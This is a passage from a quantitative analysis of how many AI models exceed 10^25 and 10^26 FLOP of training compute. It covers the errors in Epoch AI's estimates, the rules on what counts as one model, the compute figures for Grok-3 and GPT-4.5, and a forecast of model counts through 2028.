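The second row matters more for the count because imputation would have put Qwen2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the list even though it is below 10^25 FLOP. When Epoch AI left out the whole Llama 3 family at once, the estimate for Llama 3 70B was also above the threshold, at 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP against a true value of 6.3 × 10^24. Of the five models in the test that are below 10^25 FLOP, two had estimates above it.

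The test is also small. Epoch AI published seven comparisons, two of them for the same Llama model. These seven alone average 2.2, so they may be the whole test. Five of the seven estimates were too high, and DeepSeek-V2's was 4.6 times the true figure.

If the errors are lognormal, the average error implies a probability that each model is really above 10^25 FLOP. The average error is a factor of 2.2, or 0.34 orders of magnitude. That is about 0.8 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.43 orders of magnitude. A model imputed at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP is 0.20 orders of magnitude above the threshold, or a little under half a standard deviation, so its chance of really being above it is about 68%.

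| Model | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Chance of being above 10^25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10^25 | 68% each |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.2 × 10^25 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | 90% each |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 91% |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 97% |

These chances add up to 5.8, so on average about one of the seven models doesn't belong on the list. The calculation uses only the scores. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the training cost raises the chance further.

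It also assumes that the method is as likely to be too low as too high. In the seven comparisons, the typical estimate was about 1.4 times the true value. Correcting for that would put Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, each only slightly more likely than not to be above 10^25. Seven comparisons are too few to make this correction reliable, and later revisions have gone in both directions. Epoch AI has lowered its estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3.6 to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP but raised GPT-4.5 to 3.8 × 10^26, about six times the imputed figure.

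### What this does to the total

Eleven of the 33 models have estimates below 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so an error of average size would be enough to put any of them below 10^25. Four of the eleven, including Nemotron-4 340B, are high-precision models, for which an error that large is practically impossible. If only the other seven dropped out, 26 models would remain. If every estimate, including those four, were too high by slightly less than a factor of 2.2, the total would fall to 22.

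A better guess comes from applying the imputation error to all 14 low-precision models and counting the other 19 as above 10^25 FLOP. The expected number of the 14 above the threshold is then 10.8, which lowers the total from 33 to about 30. Using the same error for estimates based on costs and hardware is crude, but the total doesn't depend much on any one model.

The errors are probably correlated, though. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all trained more efficiently than the reference models, their imputed figures are all too high. If they are all too high by a factor of two, correcting them would remove Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro from the list and leave the other five. A factor of four would remove every imputed model except GPT-4.5.

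### The ten speculative models

Epoch AI has no numerical compute estimate for eight of these models, so it judged their scale from their quality and their developers' resources. For example, OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, and it had enough hardware for training at this scale. Gemini 2.0 Pro matches or beats Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Google probably built Gemini 2.5 Pro on a model at least as capable as Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google certainly had the chips for both. Epoch AI assumed that the smaller reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, used less than 10^25 FLOP.

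The argument for including GPT-4.1 is the weakest. Epoch AI listed it because it performed better than GPT-4.5 and because OpenAI had more hardware by then. But newer models can reach the same performance with less compute, which is why Epoch AI declined to impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro. GPT-4.1 also scores about the same as GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's later index (137.5 and 137.6).

The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4 is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, because Anthropic may have scaled it up from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 is larger, and Epoch AI estimates it at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The remaining three are the video models Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, which Epoch AI judged by comparing them with Meta's Movie Gen.

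Most of the ten are probably above 10^25, since all three companies had already trained models at that scale. The evidence is good enough for a rough count, but not for determining whether any particular model qualifies.

### The 22 models that Epoch AI could not rule out

Epoch AI found another 22 models that it believed were below 10^25 FLOP but could not confidently exclude. Some have a compute estimate whose confidence interval includes 10^25 FLOP. Others have no estimate, but Epoch AI thought they might exceed the threshold because they ranked highly and came from well-equipped developers. These include the video models Kling, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, and Seedance, from ByteDance.

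Llama 3 70B is well documented, but one estimate of its training compute falls just short of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Its parameters and training tokens imply 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Its 6.4 million chip-hours imply 9.8 × 10^24 at an assumed 43% utilisation, and would imply slightly more than 10^25 at 44%. Epoch AI took the geometric mean of the two estimates, 7.9 × 10^24. The estimate from parameters and tokens is probably more accurate, because some of the chip-hours may have gone on restarts and other overheads. Meta published the inputs for both estimates, but for a model with only a chip count and a guess at utilisation, the same uncertainty could decide whether it is on the list.

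Counting all 22 would bring the total to 55, which is far too high because Epoch AI thinks each of them is more likely to be below 10^25 FLOP. But any that are above it would offset low-precision models on the list that are actually below it. If each of the 22 had a one-in-seven chance of being above 10^25, about three would be, and the expected total would be back at 33. At one in four, it would be about 35. The total is therefore more certain than which models belong on the list. About 30 to 35 models is a reasonable estimate for mid-2025 under Epoch AI's rules, even though several names on the list may be wrong.

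### What counts as one model

Epoch AI does not count releases built on top of a model that is already above 10^25 FLOP, whether they come from the original developer or someone else. All the variants of Llama 3.1 405B, for example, count as one model.

Epoch AI needs some rule like this because it includes the compute of any pretrained model that a new one uses as a component. A version of Llama 3.1 405B fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars would therefore be counted at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Without the rule, the count would mostly measure how many people had fine-tuned Llama. Epoch AI expected the EU to take a similar view unless a fine-tune significantly changed a model's risk. Kumar and Manning warn, however, that companies modifying other developers' models could add to the legal count.

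The list doesn't apply the rule consistently. It includes GPT-4o, o1 and o3 as separate entries, although Epoch AI says o1 and o3 are probably built on an existing frontier model. If that model is GPT-4o, all three should count as one. In its May 2025 forecast, Epoch AI used a clearer definition and counted distinct training runs. Under that definition, GPT-4o is one model, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 together are another, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

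GPT-4 Turbo may also share a base model with GPT-4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, may share one with Gemini 2.0 Pro. Llama 4 Behemoth's place on the list is also open to question, because Meta had announced the model but had not finished training it.

A looser count that treats each dated version as a separate model adds 12. Epoch AI's table of tested models has three dated versions each of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two each of GPT-4, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and Grok-2.

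| Rule | Models above 10^25, mid-2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Every dated version of the listed models | 45 |
| The list as published | 33 |
| Without Llama 4 Behemoth | 32 |
| Also counting o1 and o3 as versions of GPT-4o | 30 |
| Also counting GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Pro as versions of earlier models | 28 |
| Also leaving out the three video models | 25 |
| Also leaving out models without a numerical estimate | 23 |

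The row with 30 is probably the closest to Epoch AI's own definition of a distinct training run, although it assumes that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for both reasoning models. If OpenAI used a base that isn't on the list, that base would count as another training run and the figure would be 31. The video models are distinct training runs, but Kumar and Manning note that it is unclear whether they count as general-purpose AI under the EU's law.

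Even the loosest row leaves out small models that are distilled from a larger one, meaning trained to imitate it. Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and according to Epoch AI's notes, Flash "implicitly includes" the larger model's training compute. Counted that way, Flash would be above 10^25 FLOP if Gemini 1.5 Pro is, but it isn't on the list. Most developers don't publish enough about how they train their small models for anyone to count them this way.

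### Twelve developers

The 33 models come from 12 developers. Eleven of the developers had a model on the list by the end of 2024, and Huawei joined in 2025 with Pangu Ultra.

| Developer | Models on the list | Highest estimate (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Google | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| xAI | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Meta | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
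| Zhipu AI | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Mistral AI | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Inflection AI | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Aramco | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

Seven of the developers are American, three are Chinese, one is French and one is Saudi. The American companies account for 26 of the 33 models.

Changing the rule on what counts as one model would not change the number of developers, because every company with a doubtful variant has other models on the list. Errors in the compute estimates could change it. Inflection AI, Aramco and Huawei have no models above 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so small downward corrections to their estimates would reduce the number of developers to nine. Kuaishou would be added if Kling turned out to be above the threshold. Adding Seedance would not affect the number, because ByteDance is already on the list.

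Some reports in 2026 gave 12 as the number of models above 10^25 FLOP. That figure appears to be the number of developers, mislabeled as the number of models, since the list had 21 models from 2023 and 2024 alone.

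## 2025: the first models above 10^26

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has two models with estimates above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The evidence for Grok-3 is good, but Claude Opus 4 is about as likely to be below the threshold as above it. The list puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, but it was probably above 10^26. xAI's Grok 4 followed in July, too late for the list. In August OpenAI released GPT-5, which probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

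### Grok-3

xAI trained Grok-3 at Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Fortune (2024) reported that Colossus came online at the start of September 2024 with 100,000 H100s. The model launched in mid-February 2025, so training took at most about 24 weeks. Epoch AI cites Grok-3 as an example when it assumes that the largest runs last about 100 days. At 40% utilisation, the hardware formula gives:

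100,000 chips × (100 × 86,400) seconds × (9.89 × 10^14) FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI's own figure is about a third higher, at 4.6 × 10^26. To reach it with the same chips, xAI would have needed 54% utilisation, or 135 days at 40%. But it may have had more chips by the end of the run. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company doubled Colossus to 200,000 chips in another 92 days, so the expansion would have finished in early December if work began at once. Alternatively, 27% utilisation would have been enough if xAI trained the model in 8-bit arithmetic.

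Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that pretraining Grok-3 took ten times as much compute as Grok-2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. Epoch AI puts Grok-2 at 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Buntz (2025), in *Musk’s xAI launches Grok 3*, reported a similar tenfold claim about the power of the new data centre, which Musk thought might be closer to fifteenfold. Buntz also gives figures from Wikipedia of 200 million chip-hours for Grok-3 and 31 million for Llama 3.1 405B.

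| Basis for the estimate | Grok-3 (FLOP) |
| --- | --- |
| 200 million chip-hours, at the FLOP per hour Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 H100s for 100 days at 30% utilisation | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| Ten times Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 H100s for 100 days at 50% utilisation | 4.3 × 10^26 |
| Fifteen times Grok-2 | 4.5 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI | 4.6 × 10^26 |

Epoch AI's estimate is the highest of these, and I wouldn't put much weight on its second digit.

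Most of the inputs originally come from Musk or xAI, so the rows are not independent either. But every row is well above 10^26 FLOP. With 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, xAI would have passed that level in 30 days.

### Grok 4 and its reinforcement learning

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI started from what it knew about Grok-3 and assumed how far xAI had scaled up, arriving at 246 million H100-hours and a cost of $490 million. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. Its total of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP would require 57% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, and at 40% those hours give 3.5 × 10^26.

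Much of Grok 4's increase in training compute over Grok-3 came from reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on this stage as it had for Grok-3. A slide at the launch showed that the two models had equal pretraining compute and that Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

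xAI didn't say whether the slide measured FLOP or chip time, and the difference is large. During reinforcement learning the chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts, which uses them less efficiently. In a separate analysis of training costs, Epoch AI assumed 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pretraining. The midpoints differ by a factor of two. The table applies several readings of the slide to a total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

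| Reading of the slide | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Share of total | Pretraining (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal FLOP | 2.5 × 10^26 | 50% | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Equal chip time, with half the utilisation | 1.7 × 10^26 | 33% | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| Equal chip time, with a quarter of the utilisation | 1.0 × 10^26 | 20% | 4.0 × 10^26 |

Epoch AI's totals suggest a smaller share. If both models used the same amount of pretraining compute and reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold, the increase from 4.6 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP implies that reinforcement learning made up only about 9% of Grok 4's total. That increase is far smaller than the error in either estimate, so the slide is probably more reliable. By any of these estimates, Grok 4's pretraining alone used more than 10^26 FLOP.

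It is less clear whether Grok 4 adds to the count. Equal pretraining compute could mean that xAI trained Grok-3's pretrained model further. Grok 4 would then be a post-trained variant, and Epoch AI, which counts distinct training runs, would list both models as one entry.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, about ten days after Grok-3. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) describes it as the company's largest model but gives no compute figure. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Kantrowitz (2025, *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*) that the model was at "that next order of magnitude". Ten times GPT-4's compute would be 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, more than three times the 6.4 × 10^25 that Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4.5 from test scores.

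But Chen's remark is consistent with either figure. When he explained the model's name, he described an order-of-magnitude gain from compute and efficiency improvements combined. If better methods contributed a factor of 3.3, the compute would be 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The hardware is better evidence. To work out what OpenAI had spent, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. It based the number of GPUs on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and on an outside estimate. The middle row of the table below uses the geometric mean of each range.

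| Chips | Days | FLOP at 40% utilisation | Utilisation that would give 6.4 × 10^25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40,000 | 90 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 21% |
| 63,000 | 122 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 165 | 5.6 × 10^26 | 5% |

OpenAI may not have reached 40% utilisation. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, said that no single cluster had enough compute and that the company had to train across several, according to the notes in *GPT 4.5*. Links between clusters are slower than links within one, which tends to lower utilisation, so the total could be too high. It could also be too low, because the Arizona site may not have held all the chips.

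GPT-4.5's price also suggests that its imputed training compute, only 1.7 times GPT-4o's, is too low. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and a model's running cost and training compute both rise with its active parameters. This is weak evidence by itself, because prices also depend on profit margins and on how many chips a company can spare.

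The imputed figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, is probably too low because the method estimates compute from a model's scores, and GPT-4.5 did poorly for its size. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. The middle estimate from the hardware is about four times the imputed figure, which is still within the method's 90% error range. Epoch AI's later estimate of 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP is outside that range but inside the range from the hardware. Under the error model used above for the list of 33, the imputed figure still leaves about a one-in-three chance that the true figure is above 10^26 FLOP.

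### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic did not disclose the size of Claude Opus 4 or the hardware used to train it. Epoch AI estimated its training compute from that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller model that probably took 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Its estimate for Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is 10^26, so the model has a 50% chance of being above that level if every point on the logarithmic scale is equally likely. If every point on an ordinary scale is equally likely, the chance is two in three. Epoch AI also suggested that Claude Opus 4 might be comparable to "next-generation" models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, but its list put the training compute of those two models on opposite sides of 10^26, a factor of seven apart.

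### One, two or three models in spring 2025

Kumar and Manning, citing Epoch AI, wrote on 24 April 2025 that two publicly available models had taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train. They didn't name the models, but they probably meant Grok-3 and GPT-4.5, since Claude Opus 4 was not out yet. Five weeks later, Epoch AI named only Grok-3 in its forecast, as the first model in its dataset estimated to be above 10^26. That doesn't rule out GPT-4.5, which came out after Grok-3. The mid-2025 list also has two models above 10^26, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4.

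| Source | Models above 10^26 | Count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kumar and Manning, 24 April | Probably Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 | 2 |
| Epoch AI's forecast, 30 May | Grok-3, named as the first | At least 1 |
| Epoch AI's mid-2025 list | Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 | 2 |
| The same list, with GPT-4.5 estimated from hardware | Grok-3, GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4 | 3 |

The number of models above 10^26 FLOP would reach four by the end of August if Grok 4 counts as a separate run. Without Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, it would be two. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has no numerical estimate and could raise either count.

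### Why few others followed

GPT-4.5 very likely took more training compute than GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Earlier generations of GPT had each taken about 100 times as much as the one before. Epoch AI gave no FLOP figure for GPT-5, but if GPT-4.5 took 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, GPT-5 could have taken half as much and still exceeded 10^26.

Epoch AI's main explanation suggests a bigger drop than that. Until about September 2024, most developers spent roughly 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Then new methods for training reasoning models made post-training far more productive, and Epoch AI estimates that a developer could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining from $200 million to $20 million. A tenfold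 cut is enough to bring a model from 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP down to the scale of GPT-4o. Epoch AI acknowledges that the estimate comes from limited data and varies by test.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, data and compute for the necessary experiments, which cost more on a larger model. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheaper to run. When it launched GPT-4.5, it said it might not keep offering the model to outside developers, because it was so expensive to run.

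Josh You gave Transformer a different reason, a shortage of chips. He estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 of them for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. Using that many for months "would be pretty irresponsible", he said, when the company also needed them for experiments and serving users. Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the data centres for a model 100 times GPT-4's size would take time to build.

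This is a good explanation for the lack of a 10^27 model, but it doesn't explain why so few developers passed 10^26. A 100-day run to 10^26 needs about 29,000 H100s, or 6% of OpenAI's supply on You's estimate. OpenAI also had enough money. At $2 per chip-hour, GPT-4.5 would have cost about $370 million to train on the middle estimate, while OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. How the largest labs chose to use their compute probably mattered more. A smaller developer such as Mistral AI would have found a single run much harder to afford.

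Others in the field described that choice similarly. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that companies have to trade off pretraining, post-training and inference (running the finished model). Sholto Douglas of Anthropic said that a lab should get its algorithms right in experiments before committing to a large run. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up".

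Epoch AI expected the saving in compute to be temporary. It cited an estimate that developers could scale up reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match pretraining after eight months, and any further increase would add substantially to a model's total compute. If xAI's slide is right, Grok 4's post-training compute was already close to its pretraining compute in July 2025.

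## April 2025: a forecast from the total supply of compute

By April 2025, two public models had passed 10^26 FLOP. That month, Kumar and Manning forecast 81 such models by the end of 2028, with a 90% prediction interval of 45 to 148. For models above 10^25 FLOP, their median forecast was 165, with an interval of 103 to 306.

The April 2025 forecast is based on estimates of how much compute developers would put into training each year, rather than simply on the trend in past model counts. It then estimates how many models of each size that compute would produce. The result depends most on the largest-model share, the fraction of a year's total training compute that goes into the largest model.

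### The model in five steps

1. Project the total compute available for AI. It grows about 4.1 times a year, which is an average of two growth rates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
2. Take the part that goes to training released models, 40% at first and 30% later. The rest goes to experiments, running finished models and other work.
3. Pick a largest-model share between 5% and 50%. Multiplying it by the year's training compute gives the size of the largest model.
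4. Divide the training compute among model sizes. On logarithmic axes, the compute used by all models up to a given size is a straight line, with a slope k between 0.9 and 1.1.
5. Draw random models in each size band until they use up the band's compute, then count the models above each level.

Repeating this with different inputs gives a range of outcomes, and so the medians and intervals.

If T is the year's total training compute and M is the size of the largest model, the straight line in step 4 means:

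compute used by models up to size m = T × (m ÷ M)^k

With k = 1, models up to a tenth of the largest model's size get a tenth of the compute, so models within an order of magnitude of the largest get the other 90%. That share is 87% if k is 0.9 and 92% if k is 1.1.

### 2023 as an example

Total training compute in 2023 was about 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP. Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 5 × 10^25 of that, a largest-model share of 37%. The four models above 10^25 took about 1.0 × 10^26 between them, going by Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimates. With k = 1, the model divides the total like this:

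| Model size (FLOP) | Compute (FLOP) | Share of total | Expected models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 90% | 6 |
| 5 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 9% | 6 |
| 5 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.9% | 6 |

Each band has a tenth as much compute as the one above it, but its models are also a tenth of the size, so the expected number is the same in every band. This leads to a short formula for k = 1, where ln is the natural logarithm:

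models above a level = (1 ÷ largest-model share) × ln(largest model ÷ level)

For 10^25 FLOP in 2023, that is 2.7 × ln(5), or 4.3 models. The actual number was four.

The formula does much worse for small models. It gives 17 models above 10^23 FLOP for 2023, whereas Epoch AI's wider dataset grew from 32 such models at the end of 2022 to 81 in April 2024. Even allowing for the extra three months, that increase is more than twice the formula's count. Much of the gap probably comes from smaller models missing from the notable-models data. These models use so little compute that omitting them barely changes the yearly total, so the forecasts for 10^25 and 10^26 are affected much less.

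### Why a low largest-model share means more large models

Suppose developers have 10^27 FLOP for training in one year. If they use half of it on one model, they have little left for others of similar size. If the largest model takes only 5%, they can train dozens.

| Largest-model share | Largest model (FLOP) | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 × 10^26 | 8 | 3 |
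| 16% | 1.6 × 10^26 | 17 | 3 |
| 5% | 5 × 10^25 | 32 | 0 |

The last column shows that lowering the share raises the count only up to a point. Once the largest model is close to the level being counted, an even lower share reduces the count. By the formula, the count above any level is highest when the largest model is about 2.7 times that level.

Something like this happened between 2023 and 2024. The 14 models from 2024 with numerical estimates add up to 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the total for the four models above 10^25 in 2023. But the largest used only 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the largest-model share was at most 12%, and it is lower once models without estimates and those below 10^25 are included. If developers had divided the same 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP as they did in 2023, with 37% in one model, the formula gives about seven models above 10^25, the largest just over 10^26. They actually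 released at least 17 models above 10^25 and none above 10^26.

### The forecast year by year

A simplified model that uses one middle value for each input comes very close to the published medians. It starts from the 2023 total, uses growth of 4.1 times a year and k = 1, and lowers the training portion from 40% to 30% in 2027. The largest-model share is 16%, the midpoint between 5% and 50% on a logarithmic scale. The cumulative counts start from the 24 models above 10^25 in the notable-models data at the end of 2024.

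| End of year | Training compute that year (FLOP) | Largest model that year (FLOP) | Cumulative above 10^25 | Cumulative above 10^26 | Cumulative above 10^27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 (actual counts) | | 3.8 × 10^25 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2.3 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^26 | 47 | 8 | 0 |
| 2026 | 9.5 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 78 | 25 | 3 |
| 2027 | 2.9 × 10^28 | 4.7 × 10^27 | 116 | 49 | 12 |
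| 2028 | 1.2 × 10^29 | 1.9 × 10^28 | 164 | 82 | 31 |

The figures for 2025 to 2028 come from the simplified version, not from Kumar and Manning's full model. For the end of 2028, the simplified version gives 164 and 82 models, and their medians are 165 and 81. The close match is partly luck, since a slightly different middle value for the largest-model share would have changed both numbers, but it does suggest that the simplified version behaves like the full model.

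### Faster than linear, slower than exponential

Kumar and Manning describe the growth in both counts as superlinear but subexponential. The simplified version adds 23 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, 31 in 2026, 38 in 2027 and 47 in 2028.

Growth in the cumulative count is still slower than exponential because the annual percentage increase keeps falling, from about two-thirds in 2026 to half in 2027 and 40% in 2028.

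Both features follow from the formula. The size of the largest model grows exponentially, but the number of models depends on its logarithm, which grows by a fixed amount each year. With growth of 4.1 times a year and a 16% share, the number of new models above 10^25 rises by about nine each year, except in 2027, when it rises by only seven because the training portion falls. The annual count therefore rises linearly, and the cumulative count rises roughly with the square of time.

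At a growth rate of 4.1 times a year, compute takes about 20 months to increase tenfold, so the annual count of models above 10^26 FLOP should roughly match the annual count above 10^25 FLOP from 20 months earlier.

### Models close to the frontier

Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028 under a frontier-relative threshold, which covers every model within one order of magnitude of the largest training run to date.

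When the threshold is one-tenth of the largest model's training compute, the formula gives the number of models above it as 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) divided by the largest model's share of the year's total compute. The number doesn't otherwise depend on the total. A share of 16% gives 14 models whether the total is 10^27 or 10^29 FLOP.

The number of models near the frontier is steady over time but uncertain, because it depends on the largest run's share of total training compute. It would be 46 with a share of 5%, and fewer than five with a share of 50%. Epoch AI's forecast from May 2025 has slightly fewer of these models, 11 a year by 2030. Its total training compute is about five times the largest run, which implies a share of 20%. The formula also gives between 11 and 12 models for that share.

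A threshold like this can also jump suddenly, which a yearly median doesn't show. From December 2023 the largest run was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, so the threshold was 5 × 10^24 FLOP. At least 19 models from 2024 were above it (the 17 on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, plus Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B). In February 2025, Grok-3 raised the threshold to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is higher than the estimate for any 2024 model. Of the 12 models on the list from the first half of 2025, only five have estimates above the new threshold, including Grok-3 and the unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth. Some of the models without estimates may also be above it.

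### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows the simplified version's results when one input at a time is changed for all four years from 2025 to 2028.

| Change | Above 10^25 by end of 2028 | Above 10^26 by end of 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 164 | 82 |
| Largest-model share of 5% | 378 | 170 |
| Largest-model share of 50% | 78 | 35 |
| Compute grows 3 times a year | 136 | 54 |
| Compute grows 3.4 times a year | 147 | 65 |
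| Compute grows 6.3 times a year | 201 | 119 |
| k = 0.9 | 197 | 91 |
| k = 1.1 | 140 | 75 |
| Training portion stays at 40% | 167 | 86 |

The largest-model share affects the forecast far more than any other input. Its two extremes give a wider range than the published 90% intervals at both levels, so uncertainty about the share could account for nearly all of their width. But the share would probably vary from year to year, as it did between 2023 and 2024, and high and low years would partly cancel out.

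The slope k affects the number of models above 10^25 FLOP more than the number above 10^26 because it mainly changes how much compute goes to models well below the frontier. By 2028, the largest model in the simplified version uses almost 2,000 times as much compute as the 10^25 threshold. Changing k from 0.9 to 1.1 changes the number of models within one order of magnitude of the largest by less than one a year.

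None of these ranges account for possible errors in Epoch AI's compute estimates, or for uncertainty about whether a post-trained variant should count as a separate model.

### Will compute grow 4.1 times a year?

The lower growth rate, 3.4, comes from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly. Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year and the leading company's share of it to grow by a factor of 1.5 a year. Multiplying the two gives 3.4, which is therefore the growth rate of the leading company's compute, not the world's.

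Dean's forecast was too low for both in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's stock roughly tripled that year, while OpenAI's grew slightly more than fourfold, from about 400,000 H100-equivalents (units of capacity equal to one H100 chip) to 1.7 million. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022.

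A rate of 4.1 therefore fits OpenAI well but is too high for the world. Whether OpenAI's rate or the world's is the better guide depends on who trains the models. Most models above 10^26 FLOP will probably come from the companies with the most compute, while the count above 10^25 includes more models from small developers, who have to share the remaining compute.

The large companies' compute also can't grow faster than the world's total indefinitely. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. They would have about 80% of the total within five years. After that, their growth would have to slow to the world's rate unless chip production sped up.

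Growth in the world's supply of compute may be slowing too. Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in the total stock will eventually fall to the same rate. I suspect 4.1 is somewhat too high for the period to 2028. Replacing it with 3 lowers the forecast for 10^25 by only 17%, from 164 to 136, but lowers the forecast for 10^26 by about a third.

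### How much compute goes to released models

The 40% for training also comes from Dean, who estimated it for OpenAI and called that part of his work "a best guess not an informed forecast". He estimated that the share would stay at 40% through 2026, then fall to 30% in early 2027 and 20% by the end of that year.

The 40% figure looks much too high as an estimate of the share of compute that went into released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent only about $500 million on the final training runs of released models in 2024. That is roughly 10% of its research and development compute spending, or 7% of its total compute spending including the $1.8 billion that Epoch AI estimates it spent running its models. Denain and Wu found similar proportions of research and development spending at two Chinese companies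 that had disclosed their finances before going public, with 12% at Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) and 23% at MiniMax.

Those percentages are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Final runs usually keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of FLOP is higher than their share of spending. Dean estimated OpenAI's total compute for 2024 at 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If GPT-4.5 took 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, as Epoch AI later estimated, it used 15% of that total, still well below 40%. The comparison is rough because Dean assumed 30% utilisation for all of OpenAI's chips.

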